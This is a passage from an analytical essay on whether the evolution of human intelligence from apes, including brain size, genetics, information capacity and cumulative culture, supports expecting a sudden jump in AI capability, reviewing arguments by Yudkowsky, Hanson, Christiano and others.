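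Critics reply that larger primate brains devote a larger share to prefrontal cortex, so a high human share is no surprise. Brodmann's figures allow a rough test. A marmoset's brain is about 8 cubic centimeters, so between marmoset and chimpanzee the brain grows almost fiftyfold while the prefrontal share nearly doubles. Extending that trend to a brain of human size gives a share of about 21%, well short of 30%. Taken at face value, his figures suggest that scaling alone doesn't explain the human share. But they are more than a century old, and researchers who later measured the whole frontal cortex with brain scanners found that it takes up much the same share in humans as in other great apes. *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior* (2025), a preprint, puts the human prefrontal expansion at about 1.9-fold relative to macaques,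 but macaques are monkeys, so the comparison can't show how much of the expansion happened after our lineage split from the chimpanzees'.

The brain's connections and the pace of its development changed too. The arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibers that links frontal and temporal areas involved in language, reaches much further into the temporal lobe in humans than in chimpanzees. Human brains also develop more slowly. A newborn chimpanzee's brain is about 40% of its adult size, while a newborn human's is under 30%, and human nerve fibers keep gaining insulation well into adulthood.

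A change in the timing of development can alter what a brain learns as well as how it grows. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that slow motor development in the first year of life helps make humans a species that learns from others. A young chimpanzee can soon move about and explore alone, but a human infant is alert long before it can crawl, so it spends months watching its caregivers.

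Evolution lengthened some processes and extended some existing pathways without creating a new organ. A few mutations can be enough for either change. The redesign seems to have needed little new machinery, though finding the right processes to lengthen may still have taken a long search.

### The fossil record of brain size

The earliest hominins had brains of around 350 cubic centimeters, a little smaller than those of living great apes. By the late Stone Age the average for *Homo sapiens* had reached 1,499, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. Most of the growth came in the last two million years. *Australopithecus*, which lived roughly halfway between the split from chimpanzees and today, still had a brain of about 450 cubic centimeters.

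Researchers disagree about whether brains grew in steps. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined data from fourteen earlier studies and sorted the fossils into periods of 100,000 years. He found that brain size was roughly stable from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, was stable again until 0.7 million years ago, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. *Early Human Speciation, Brain Expansion and Dispersal Influenced by African Climate Pulses* describes a gradual trend with large jumps, one of 80% about 1.9 million years ago, as *Homo erectus* appeared, and another about 100,000 years ago.

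Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, separated brain growth within species from differences between species. They found that most of the increase happened within species, and that it was faster in more recent ones. This contradicts *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, which treats the long periods without growth as evidence against steady change within species. Both papers rely on few fossils, and whether an increase counts as happening within a species or between two species depends on where one draws the line between them.

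There is more agreement that growth sped up. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* compares four statistical models of how hominin brains grew relative to their bodies. Lower scores are better, and extra complexity raises a model's score. Random drift scores −14.6, a steady trend −17.6, acceleration −21.9, and acceleration with a trend −23.4. Both accelerating models do meaningfully better than drift, but their scores are too close to give much reason to prefer one over the other. Yudkowsky noted that stronger selection on brains could produce such an acceleration without any change in how easily brains improve.

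Gingerich also measured how much brain size changed from one generation to the next. The typical step was 0.15 standard deviations, almost exactly what biologists see in living populations in the field. If one standard deviation was about 100 cubic centimeters, each step was 15, and 67 steps in the same direction would have added 1,000 cubic centimeters in under 2,000 years. The real increase took a thousand times longer, so nearly all the steps must have cancelled out. Larger brains could apparently evolve easily, but for most of the period their benefits didn't outweigh their drawbacks, which fits the idea that food was the limit.

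Even Gingerich's faster phase of brain growth lasted half a million years, or about 20,000 generations. If hominins crossed a threshold that suddenly made brains far more useful, it did not produce a sudden change in brain size.

Several species also don't fit a simple link between brain size and success. Neanderthals died out despite having brains as large as ours. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives *Homo naledi*, a species found near Johannesburg, a brain of only 465 to 610 cubic centimeters, although it lived at the same time as Neanderthals and perhaps the first *Homo sapiens*. *Homo floresiensis*, a species about a meter tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimeters. Our own brains have shrunk since the late Stone Age, the same period in which farming, cities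 and science appeared, so more brain tissue doesn't explain the power humans gained in the last 12,000 years.

### Genetic differences

The claim that humans and chimpanzees differ in about 1% of their DNA goes back to the first chimpanzee genome, published in 2005. Researchers lined up 2.4 billion letters of DNA from each species and found that 1.23% differed. In 2018, *MUMmer4*, a paper on software for comparing genomes, repeated the comparison with better versions of both genomes. It covered 2.78 billion letters and found a difference of 1.93%, partly because it included more sequence and probably also because it counted more small insertions and deletions.

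Both figures leave out DNA that doesn't line up at all, and early ape genomes had many gaps. *A high-quality bonobo genome refines the analysis of hominid evolution* reports that the first genome of the bonobo, the chimpanzee's closest relative, had more than 108,000 gaps and lacked most of its segmental duplications, which are long stretches of DNA that occur in more than one copy. The complete genomes of 2025 filled these gaps. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* compared all the apes, not just humans and chimpanzees, and found that between 12.5% and 27.3% of one ape's genome did not match another's one to one.

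That does not mean humans and chimpanzees are ten times more different than biologists had thought, because some of the mismatch comes from the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA, and much of the rest lies in parts of the chromosomes that contain few genes. The percentage also reflects the number of differing letters rather than the number of mutations, so a single accident that copies a stretch of 100,000 letters adds as much to the total as 100,000 separate single-letter mutations. Even the old figure, 1.23% of 2.4 billion letters, is about 30 million differences, though most of them probably do nothing. We cannot tell from either percentage how many changes it took to make a human brain.

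Researchers are therefore looking for the particular changes that matter. A difference between one human genome and one chimpanzee genome may only reflect variation between individuals. *Intraspecific sequence variation and complete genomes* lines up complete genomes from several people and several individuals of other ape species to distinguish changes all humans share from ordinary variation.

Some of the best candidates are in the duplicated stretches missing from the old genomes. ARHGAP11B, NOTCH2NL and SRGAP2C are all partial copies of older genes, and chimpanzees have no working version of them. ARHGAP11B arose about five million years ago, and a later single-letter change gave its protein a new ending. The gene increases the number of dividing cells that produce neurons in the growing cortex, and when researchers put it into marmoset fetuses, the cortex grew larger and more folded.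 NOTCH2NL, which is three to four million years old, delays the point at which dividing cells turn into neurons. If every founder cell divided once more before that point, the number of neurons would double, so tripling the number takes fewer than two extra rounds. SRGAP2C, which arose about 2.4 million years ago, slows the maturing of connections between neurons and lets each neuron form more of them.

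*The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* proposes a similar mechanism that started much earlier. DUF1220 is a short stretch of protein-coding DNA that occurs many times in primate genomes. Under this hypothesis, extra copies increased the number of neurons from monkeys to apes to humans. If so, the human lineage only sped up a trend that began in its ancestors.

These genes fit the idea that the change was small, since a copying accident and one altered letter are among the simplest mutations. But nobody knows how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees they explain. ARHGAP11B can't explain much alone, because *Australopithecus* still had a nearly ape-sized brain two million years after the copy appeared.

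### The information-capacity hypothesis

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi (2024) try to explain why human intelligence is so different in kind if the brain mostly grew. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, they argue that the difference is general, in that human brains can store more information and pass more of it between memory, attention and learning in a given time. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which trace human intelligence to one special ability such as grammar or reading other minds. Language experts tend to choose language and social psychologists tend to choose social reasoning, and each choice leaves the other abilities unexplained.

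The hypothesis predicts that other species will partly succeed at supposedly human tasks, that species will differ on very simple tests of memory and learning, and that small increases in capacity can produce new kinds of ability. Plenty of evidence supports the second prediction. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in about five hours, while baboons needed three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. When people and baboons repeated a series of locations, baboons did reliably better than chance only up to three or four locations, and people up to six. Memories fade about three times faster in pigeons than in monkeys, and three times faster in monkeys than in humans.

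The prediction about new kinds of ability is the one that matters for the AI debate. A learner who can hold only three items will never notice that ABAB repeats, because the repetition doesn't exist until the fourth letter. Cantlon and Piantadosi generalize this with a computer model that looks for short programs to describe a sequence. For *abbabbabb*, it might find "pair *a* with *bb*, and repeat three times". A pattern is worth learning only if the program is shorter than the sequence. For short sequences no such program exists, so even a perfect learner can only memorize them. In the model, patterns become detectable once memory exceeds four or five items. The exact threshold must depend on which operations the model starts with, but there must be some threshold.

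They also cite a result from the theory of computation. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log(*n*)), where *n* is the length of the input, can recognize only the simplest class of patterns, which excludes the nested structures of human language. This supports their case less well than the ABAB example does, because the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer, and every real brain has a fixed amount of memory. The theorem therefore puts humans and chimpanzees in the same class.

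If the hypothesis is right, premise 1 is true in a strong sense, because a modest increase in one general quantity produced language, mathematics and complex tools. But these abilities need not have arrived together. Children can handle relations between two things at about two years old, between three at about five, and between four at about eleven. If different skills need different amounts of capacity, a steady rise in capacity increases total ability in many small steps. Cantlon and Piantadosi draw a parallel with neural networks, where some abilities improve smoothly with size and others appear suddenly, though they note that researchers dispute this.

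Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that human brains gained capacity because the human fetus spends longer producing neurons, which makes them denser. But Herculano-Houzel's counts show that the human brain has the expected mass for its number of neurons, so its neurons are unlikely to be unusually dense. The hypothesis is more plausible if the gain came from the total number of neurons, which the extra time would also increase.

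The 2024 paper does not seem to have a published rebuttal, but other work casts doubt on some of its evidence. *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory* (Reindl, Seed and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests with arbitrary sequences make animals look worse than they are. In earlier work, bonobos failed to learn in 2,400 trials to press one button after seeing blue then yellow and another after any other order. Reindl and colleagues gave chimpanzees a task in which the order mattered physically. An experimenter dropped a paper towel and a piece of food into a tube, and the food stayed in the tube only if the towel went in first. Of the five chimpanzees that took the full version of the test, none reached the required score within the planned 300 trials, and one reached it after 324. Too few chimpanzees finished the comparison version to show whether the physical link helped.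 The result is weak evidence that chimpanzees have better sequence memory than earlier tests suggested, and better evidence that those tests also measure whether an animal understands what the experimenter wants.

*Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that the rows of marks the first modern humans in Central Europe carved on objects required about as much information capacity as the earliest protocuneiform, the forerunner of writing in Mesopotamia. Humans therefore had the capacity for something close to writing some 35,000 years before anyone wrote. This gives the capacity hypothesis some support, but it also limits it, because capacity may have been necessary for civilization but clearly wasn't enough. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023) argues against the hypothesis, attributing human achievement to the sharing of information across communities and generations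 rather than to the raw computing power of individual brains.

### Observation selection effects

All this evidence comes from a lineage that evolved human intelligence, and only such a lineage can look back on its own history. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom raise it against the common argument that engineers should be able to produce human-level intelligence fairly soon because blind evolution did. They then try to save the argument with evidence less distorted by the effect, such as the timing of events in Earth's history and abilities that evolved more than once.

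Yudkowsky explains the timing evidence in his 2013 report with a story about burglars. Many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes ten or even a hundred hours on average. A few get lucky and open all five. On average, they will have spent no longer on the hundred-hour lock than on the ten-hour lock, because anyone who spent much time on it ran out of time. Suppose lock A takes anywhere from 0 to 200 hours to open, with every time equally likely, and lock B takes anywhere from 0 to 20. The chance of opening A in 1.5 to 1.6 hours and B in 0.4 to 0.5 is one in 400,000. The chance is the same if the two times are swapped. Among those who succeed, very hard steps therefore take no longer on average than merely hard ones, and the steps are evenly spaced on average.

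This lets us estimate the chance that the last stretch to humans contained a hard step. If five hard steps were spread at random over four billion years of life on Earth, the chance that a particular one took no more than seven million years is a little under 1%. For the fifty million years that Yudkowsky counts from mouse-like ancestors to humans, the chance is about 6%. He calls a hard step in that longer period improbable but not impossible.

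This reasoning depends on when the step to human intelligence first became possible. The chance is under 1% only if that happened at the split from chimpanzees. If any animal with a fairly clever brain could have taken the step, there was much more time for it to happen, in many lineages. If it became possible 300 million years ago, the chance would be about 32%, and the step could easily have been hard. Shulman leaves this possibility open in a set of slides on the same topic. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm, which suggests that getting that far is relatively easy. But getting from there to human intelligence could still be hard.

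We also can't tell how hard the step was from the absence of other technological species. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) suggests that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins or other primates, and that our species then drove the others to extinction. If so, we would look unique even if the step was easy.

Shulman's slides also mention that the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend, and that only planets with such an ancestor would produce anyone to notice. The primate rule would be a natural example, since a brain whose neurons stay small as their number grows can become very large without overburdening the body. The step from ape to human could then have been short and easy for evolution, but only because an earlier and much less likely event had produced a design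 that scales. For AI, the corresponding question is whether current designs can be extended in the same way.

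## Individual intelligence or accumulated culture?

The second premise of the argument is that a modest change in the brain made one species enormously powerful. But that power may instead come from cumulative culture, the knowledge that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone. Nearly everything humans make, from bread to spacecraft, depends on it. A human who grew up without this knowledge would still have the larger brain but could do very little. If culture accounts for most of human power, the human example is weaker evidence about what happens when someone slightly improves a mind.

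### Apes and two-year-olds

Human adults differ from chimpanzees in both brain and upbringing, so comparing adults can't show which matters more. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) instead compares apes with children aged two and a half, who have human brains but are years away from reading, arithmetic and school.

They were testing the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It holds that humans evolved special skills for communicating with other people, learning from them and working out what they want, and that children use these skills to absorb most of what makes human adults so capable. The rival view is that larger brains make humans better at every kind of thinking, in which case children should beat apes by about the same margin on every sort of test.

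The team gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees from sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, 32 orangutans from a care center in Indonesia and 105 children from a German city. In the physical tasks, participants had to keep track of a reward as the experimenter moved it, pick the larger of two amounts, or pull in food with a stick. In the social tasks, they had to copy the solution to a simple but not obvious problem, follow someone's gaze, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do.

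| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading gaze and intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

Children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and children did twice as well on the social ones, as the cultural hypothesis predicts. But a few tasks have a large effect on these averages. The tie on causes and tools depends on one task, using a stick, at which 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded and only 23% of the children. On the other three tasks in that group, the children led by 80% to 63%. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability may therefore be an understanding of hidden causes,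 including other people's thoughts. Leaving out the copying problems shrinks the gap on the social tasks from 38 points to 20.

The children's age also makes the tie hard to interpret. The chimpanzees were between 3 and 21 years old, averaging 10, so children whose brains were still growing scored about the same as animals that were mostly much more mature. This could mean that the two species have similar general abilities, or that the children were partway to a much higher level. Some tasks were also too easy to show a difference. Both species scored above 90% on spatial memory, so the test can't rule out the larger human memory that Cantlon and Piantadosi emphasize.

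All the testers were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies of the same social tasks, apes did about as well with a human partner as with one of their own species. They also mention that domestic dogs do better than chimpanzees on such social tasks and worse on physical ones. Dogs have not developed technology, so skill at reading people is not enough by itself to produce it.

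### What chimpanzees learn from each other

Chimpanzees do have traditions. Researchers compared nine wild populations and listed 69 behaviors, such as cracking nuts with stones or using leaves as sponges. They removed those that were universal, very rare or easy to explain by local conditions, and judged the remaining 39 probably cultural. Henrich and Tennie, in *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans*, think this filter is unreliable, because a useful tradition may well spread everywhere or suit the local environment. Genetic differences between the groups are also hard to rule out.

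Researchers are more confident that chimpanzees copy poorly. In the usual experiment, an animal watches a trained demonstrator open a puzzle box in one of two ways, and researchers check whether it then uses the same way. One large study gave eight such tasks to two-year-old children and four species of great ape. The children used the demonstrator's method whether they saw a full demonstration, a failed attempt or only the end result. The apes copied only after full demonstrations and in only one of the two sets of tasks, and the effect appeared only when researchers pooled all their attempts. Older children and adults copy even more accurately than two-year-olds.

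Chimpanzees are also conservative. In another experiment, they kept using the solution they had first found for themselves even when most of their group used a different one. They switched when the other solution gave them five times as much food.

Chimpanzees don't seem to teach either. Their young take years to learn to fish for termites, dip for ants and crack nuts, watching first their mothers and later other experienced adults. Mothers let them play with tools and steal food, but in long-term studies at several sites, researchers never saw a mother point, guide a learner's hands or hand over a tool. The one possible exception is that mothers with infants tend to dip for ants at trails, which are less productive than nests but also less dangerous. Henrich and Tennie add that parents in small foraging societies do much less active teaching than Western parents, so Western-style teaching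 can't be what made human culture possible.

Researchers still dispute whether any chimpanzee tradition is cumulative. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes the case for cumulative culture that the primatologist Christophe Boesch made after more than 30 years of fieldwork. Some groups use complicated techniques to crack nuts, extract honey or reach underground termites, and Boesch thinks they built these on simpler techniques that chimpanzees share more widely. But nobody observed this happening, and *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* notes that a chimpanzee could often work out such skills alone, given enough time.

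Experiments have tested the separate abilities that cumulative culture needs. In *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013) gave chimpanzees a straw and a container of juice with a small hole. Some dipped the straw and licked it, while others sucked through it, which gets far more juice. The dippers switched to sucking after watching others do it. By contrast, *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* found that only a few chimpanzees that had practiced a laborious method switched to a better one they had seen. Most switched only when the experimenters made the old method much worse. Most of them then combined parts of the two methods when given the original puzzle again.

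*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024) provides the best recent evidence that chimpanzees can learn what they cannot invent. The researchers gave two groups a puzzle box that required several steps, and no chimpanzee solved it in three months. They then trained one animal in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. The result removes one of the clearest supposed differences between chimpanzees and humans. But the first solution came from human trainers, and the chimpanzees did not improve on it, so the study shows that they have one ingredient of cumulative culture, not that they build on what they learn.

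The gap in copying between chimpanzees and humans therefore seems to be large but a matter of degree. This does not settle when hominins reached the human level of copying or how quickly it made them powerful.

### The slow rise to dominance

*Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) summarizes the archaeological record as follows. The dates in the last two rows are approximate.

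| Time before present | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| 3.4 million years | Signs that australopithecines used stone flakes |
| 2.5 million years | Makers strike simple flakes from stones to butcher animals |
| 1.8 million years | Symmetrical hand axes, associated with *Homo erectus* |
| 300,000 years | Wooden spears, big-game hunting, dwellings with hearths |
| 200,000 years | Flakes struck from carefully prepared stones, by Neanderthals and later also by early *Homo sapiens* |
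| 90,000 to 65,000 years | Abstract art, barbed bone points and shell ornaments in Africa |
| 45,000 to 35,000 years | Standardized tool kits, elaborate shelters, materials carried over long distances |
| 12,000 years | Farming |
| 250 years | Industry |

Hominins made hand axes for more than a million years, or over 40,000 generations, with little change in the archaeological record. Researchers disagree about when culture became cumulative. According to Lewis and Laland, many archaeologists think *Homo erectus* already relied heavily on accumulated knowledge. Herrmann and colleagues doubt that it had the necessary social skills, because its brain grew quickly in childhood, as a chimpanzee's does, and its groups left few signs of distinct local cultures. These views put the start of human-style culture more than a million years apart.

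*Homo sapiens* was not obviously dominant for most of its existence. Common estimates put the human population just before farming at a few million. People with brains at least as large as ours lived in small bands and shared the world with other hominins until about 40,000 years ago.

When humans became dominant depends on the measure. By geographical range, they were far ahead of other apes tens of thousands of years ago, having reached Australia and the Americas before anyone farmed. Many large animals disappeared after humans arrived, though researchers still disagree about how much of this was due to hunting and how much to climate. By output or control over other species, most of the gap opened in the last few thousand years, with no matching change in the brain.

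Hanson treats this history as a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly steady growth in the world economy. He estimates that the economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, the last being slightly faster than today's pace. Growth thus sped up more than 200-fold with farming and about 60-fold with industry. In his posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, he attributes such changes to rare bursts in which a set of tools help improve one another. He thinks at most three such bursts in history have had a large and lasting effect on world growth.

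These changes look sudden on a graph of the last million years, but people living through them would have noticed little at first. Farming took thousands of years to spread. Hanson also thinks the later changes were less lopsided than the first. Humans displaced their relatives almost completely, while farming and industry spread to many societies, mainly because information leaked from one group to another. He finds this reassuring about AI because it makes a single group less likely to leave everyone else behind.

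Hanson gives the example of Douglas Engelbart, who saw as early as 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968, Engelbart's team had demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It then lost most of its funding and broke up, without ever becoming dramatically productive. Hanson concludes that building powerful tools takes thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few key ideas. Yudkowsky responds that farming is too low a standard for comparison with AI. He thinks human brains took over and Engelbart's team did not because of differences in how quickly the results of each improvement could feed into the next and how much each success helped bring about another.

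### How long a copied skill lasts

A small change in copying ability might explain how culture could stay nearly constant for a million years and then grow. Suppose that one person teaches a skill to one pupil, who later teaches another, and so on, and that each copy succeeds with probability *p*. The skill survives *t* copies with probability *p*ᵗ. Adding these probabilities over all generations gives the average number of generations the skill lasts, 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*).

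If each generation has a 90% chance of passing on a skill, the skill lasts 10 generations on average, or 250 years. At 95% it lasts 20 generations, and at 99% it lasts 100, or 2,500 years. Going from 90% to 99% cuts the failures to a tenth. If someone improves the skill once every 20 generations on average, then at 90% it gains an average of half an improvement before it disappears. At 95% it gains one, and at 99% it gains five.

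The formula alone has no threshold, because the lifetime rises smoothly with *p*. A threshold appears once existing skills help to produce new ones. Lewis and Laland simulated a group that began with two skills. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented a skill from scratch, combined two, modified one or lost one. The rate of loss stood for copying accuracy, since skills last longer when they are copied accurately. When more than half of the steps were losses, the group often had no culture at all. When 40% were losses, it built up a large and complex collection of skills.

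The dividing line is one half because each step of the simulation adds or removes one skill, so the collection can keep growing only if additions outnumber losses. The figure therefore doesn't tell us how accurately a hominin had to copy, and Lewis and Laland say that nobody has measured typical copying fidelity in different species. The more general result is that a gradual improvement in copying can take a population from a net loss of skills to a net gain. Fermi's pile behaved the same way when *k* passed 1. In a second set of simulations, which let the four rates vary independently, loss remained the most important factor.

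Low loss did not guarantee rapid growth. The number of skills grew exponentially when groups mostly modified and combined skills they already had, but leveled off when they relied more on inventing skills from scratch. In both cases, losses occurred at 40% of the steps and larger collections changed faster.

The single chain of teachers and pupils leaves out learning from several people. *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) models a population in which each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability *p*. If everyone learns from one randomly chosen teacher, the share of people with the skill is multiplied by *p* every generation and eventually reaches zero. If each learner can try with *n* different teachers, the skill persists whenever *p* times *n* is greater than 1. Two teachers are enough if copying works more than half the time. With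 ten, copying that works only 23% of the time keeps the skill in 90% of the population. Living in larger and better-connected groups can therefore preserve skills, just as copying more accurately can.

For hand axes to last 40,000 generations, copying could have failed only about once in 40,000 attempts if each hominin had learned from just one other. Enquist and colleagues think that even 90% success is rare among humans. So hominins must have learned from several others, or hand axes must have been fairly easy to reinvent. Accurate copying matters most for skills that are hard to reinvent.

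Other models put the threshold elsewhere. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, large brains and heavy reliance on learning from others evolve under a wide range of conditions once fidelity exceeds 85%, provided that social learning is already widespread. If most individuals begin by learning on their own, which is more plausible, the threshold rises to nearly 100%. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) finds that accurate copying may evolve only under stricter conditions than social learning in general, which could explain why many animals learn from each other but few build on what they learn. Truskanov and Prat argue in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world* that exact copying works best in a world that doesn't change, and that learners who copy roughly and adjust by trial and error may preserve a behavior better.

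Experiments with people support the basic idea. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which volunteers pass paper airplanes, baskets or solutions to problems along a chain. The results are more likely to improve if participants can teach or talk, and if the groups are larger or partly connected. Participants don't need to understand why a design works, as long as they copy the successful ones.

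If something like this happened to hominins, a small change in the brain had an enormous effect, and premise 2 is true. But most of the effect came long after the change, because knowledge had to accumulate first.

### Can the gain happen twice?

Acquiring cumulative culture may be a one-time gain, in which case we could not expect a similar leap from an AI that is already past that point. Yudkowsky works through this possibility in his 2013 report as a chain of replies. He starts from the fact that humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate far better. The more of the moon landing we attribute to population and language, the less we can attribute to better brains.

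One objection is that culture and intelligence work together. Chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if they could transfer skills directly from brain to brain. The skeptic grants this but replies that no single human brain discovered and harnessed electricity either. Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across people and centuries. If this ability is a threshold, it can be crossed only once, and humans have already crossed it.

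Yudkowsky replies that humans may be "more like 1% over the threshold than 99% over it". Humans pass on knowledge slowly and lose much of it along the way. AIs might transfer complete skills perfectly, or make thousands of copies of an Einstein that share their thoughts.

The skeptic's answer is that the first 1% of sharing may have brought most of the benefit. Suppose a civilization has a hundred million people, and its achievements depend on the largest amount of thinking it can combine. If nobody can share anything, that amount is one person's thinking. If people can share 1% of their thinking, it is equal to a million people's, and if they can share 99%, it is equal to 99 million people's. Going from no sharing to 1% multiplies the amount by a million, while going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only 99. On the same assumptions, a hundred million people who share 1% of their thinking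 would achieve more than a thousand who share all of it.

Yudkowsky objects that any noise in the process would blur the calculation's clean threshold. He adds that the printing press and the industrial revolution that followed together seem to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which would be odd if the first small amount of sharing brought nearly all the gains. This history is good evidence that better communication kept bringing gains long after humans had language. It is weaker evidence for a sudden gain, since about three centuries separate Gutenberg's press from the industrial revolution, and many other things changed in between.

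He also considers the idea that human minds crossed a threshold of generality. Humans can grasp ideas that chimpanzees apparently cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps a mind that can do this can think about anything. He finds this less convincing than the argument from communication. Some people try hard and never understand linear algebra, even though, with unlimited time and paper, they could carry out by hand the steps of a program that does. A mind that could quickly develop suitable concepts for any problem would be well beyond human minds.

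He concludes that humans have probably crossed some thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that we have crossed all the large ones. Humans can't expand onto new hardware, rewrite their own source code or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. This is a reasonable argument that further gains are possible, but it doesn't establish how large the next one would be or whether it would come all at once.

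### What culture implies for AI

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the cultural intelligence hypothesis, based on how AI systems learn. For human ancestors, being good at learning from others brought little benefit until there was enough culture to learn from, and culture could not accumulate without good learners. Once both began to grow, each strengthened the other. A language model, by contrast, starts with a vast body of human writing. Its developers reward it from the beginning for using that writing, and the amount of human knowledge in it changes only slowly. On this view, AI has already received what made humans powerful, and its ability to use it should improve steadily, without a second leap of the same kind.

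Apes raised by humans are a partial test of this argument because they also grow up surrounded by human culture. According to Henrich and Tennie, apes with extensive human upbringing generally learn from others better than apes without it. Yet none has learned algebra or written a book. Culture helps only a mind that can absorb it, so an AI might still improve abruptly if some change let it use what it had already been reading. Written text also leaves out much of what people learn by watching and practicing.

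The argument also assumes that AI systems add little to the stock of knowledge. Once they make many discoveries, what each new system can learn will depend on how capable earlier systems were. This would be a feedback loop like the one human ancestors entered.

That possibility leads to the other inference, Yudkowsky's suggestion that copying and sharing between AIs would be a new threshold. Computers copy files almost without error, so *p* in the formula is very nearly 1, and a skill lasts as long as someone keeps the file. A human expert's pupils need years to learn what the expert knows, but a copy of an AI model has all the original's abilities immediately.

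But developers have been able to make exact copies since the first computer programs, so exact copying can't by itself cause a jump at some later date. The new ability would be for many copies to learn different things as they work and then combine them quickly and with little loss. In Lewis and Laland's simulation, the groups whose culture grew exponentially were the ones that combined and modified what they kept. A thousand copies with the same ideas would have little to combine. If they instead pooled what they had learned on different problems, their culture might accumulate much faster than human culture ever has, because no copy would have to spend a childhood learning it first.

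## The 2018 reply: evolution was not selecting for technology

In a February 2018 essay, Paul Christiano barely disputes the first two premises. He accepts that a small change to an ape may have had enormous effects, and his explanation even gives a reason to expect them. He rejects premise 3, the claim that the size of the effect reflects how minds work in general. He thinks it reflects what natural selection happened to favor at each stage, and that AI developers favor something different.

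Christiano needed a reply because the human case looks like a counterexample to his principle that a somewhat worse but still useful version of something usually comes before a very good one. In his 2021 comments on the essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky says that chimpanzees have at least 95% of human "brain tech" but less than 10% of humans' environmental impact.

Christiano answers that "chimps are nearly useless because they aren't optimized to be useful", not because evolution was selecting for usefulness and failed until it produced humans. Evolution's sudden success after a long failure would be a warning to AI developers if it had been selecting for usefulness, as they are, but it tells them little if it wasn't.

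### The passage on chimpanzees

In the passage, which Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argues that chimpanzee evolution hardly selected for making technology, doing science or accumulating knowledge. These abilities add little to a chimpanzee's success at finding food, keeping its place in the group, mating and raising young. He says they do overlap with the abilities a chimpanzee needs, and that this overlap is the only reason evolution eventually produced humans.

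A trait that selection has hardly acted on can probably still be improved easily. A farmer whose family has bred cattle for milk for fifty generations will struggle to get much more milk, but might quickly breed faster cattle. Christiano therefore thinks we shouldn't be surprised if simple changes to a chimpanzee would make it much better at designing technology or accumulating culture.

Selection can also quickly begin to favor a trait that it barely affected before. In a group that uses few tools, a slightly better toolmaker gains almost nothing. Once the group depends on tools for its food, the same difference in skill can determine whose children survive. Christiano expects no such shift in AI, because developers want useful systems from the beginning.

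Christiano allows one exception. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, adjusts a network's internal numbers in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors on a few examples. It doesn't train a skill that would not yet reduce those errors, but the skill may develop quickly once the network has learned other skills that make it useful. Christiano says this often happens within a training run, but not across the AI research community as a whole. Ngo doubts that the community will continue to avoid such rapid gains.

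An obvious objection is that evolution has always selected for inclusive fitness, and that humans, its greatest success, were a sudden jump in its results. Christiano gives two reasons why selecting for fitness is very different from selecting for world domination. Selection can't favor a skill because it will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts on individuals, while the benefits of human intelligence go largely to groups.

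An example shows how much the second reason can matter. Suppose someone in a band of 50 people invents a better spear and teaches everyone to make it, and each of them then has 1% more surviving children. If people have two surviving children on average, the band gains one extra child, and the inventor's share is 0.02 of a child. If the inventor's average relatedness to the other 49 is 5%, their gains add another 0.049. The inventor's inclusive fitness rises by 0.069, or about 7% of what the band gained. Any time the inventor lost by teaching reduces this further.

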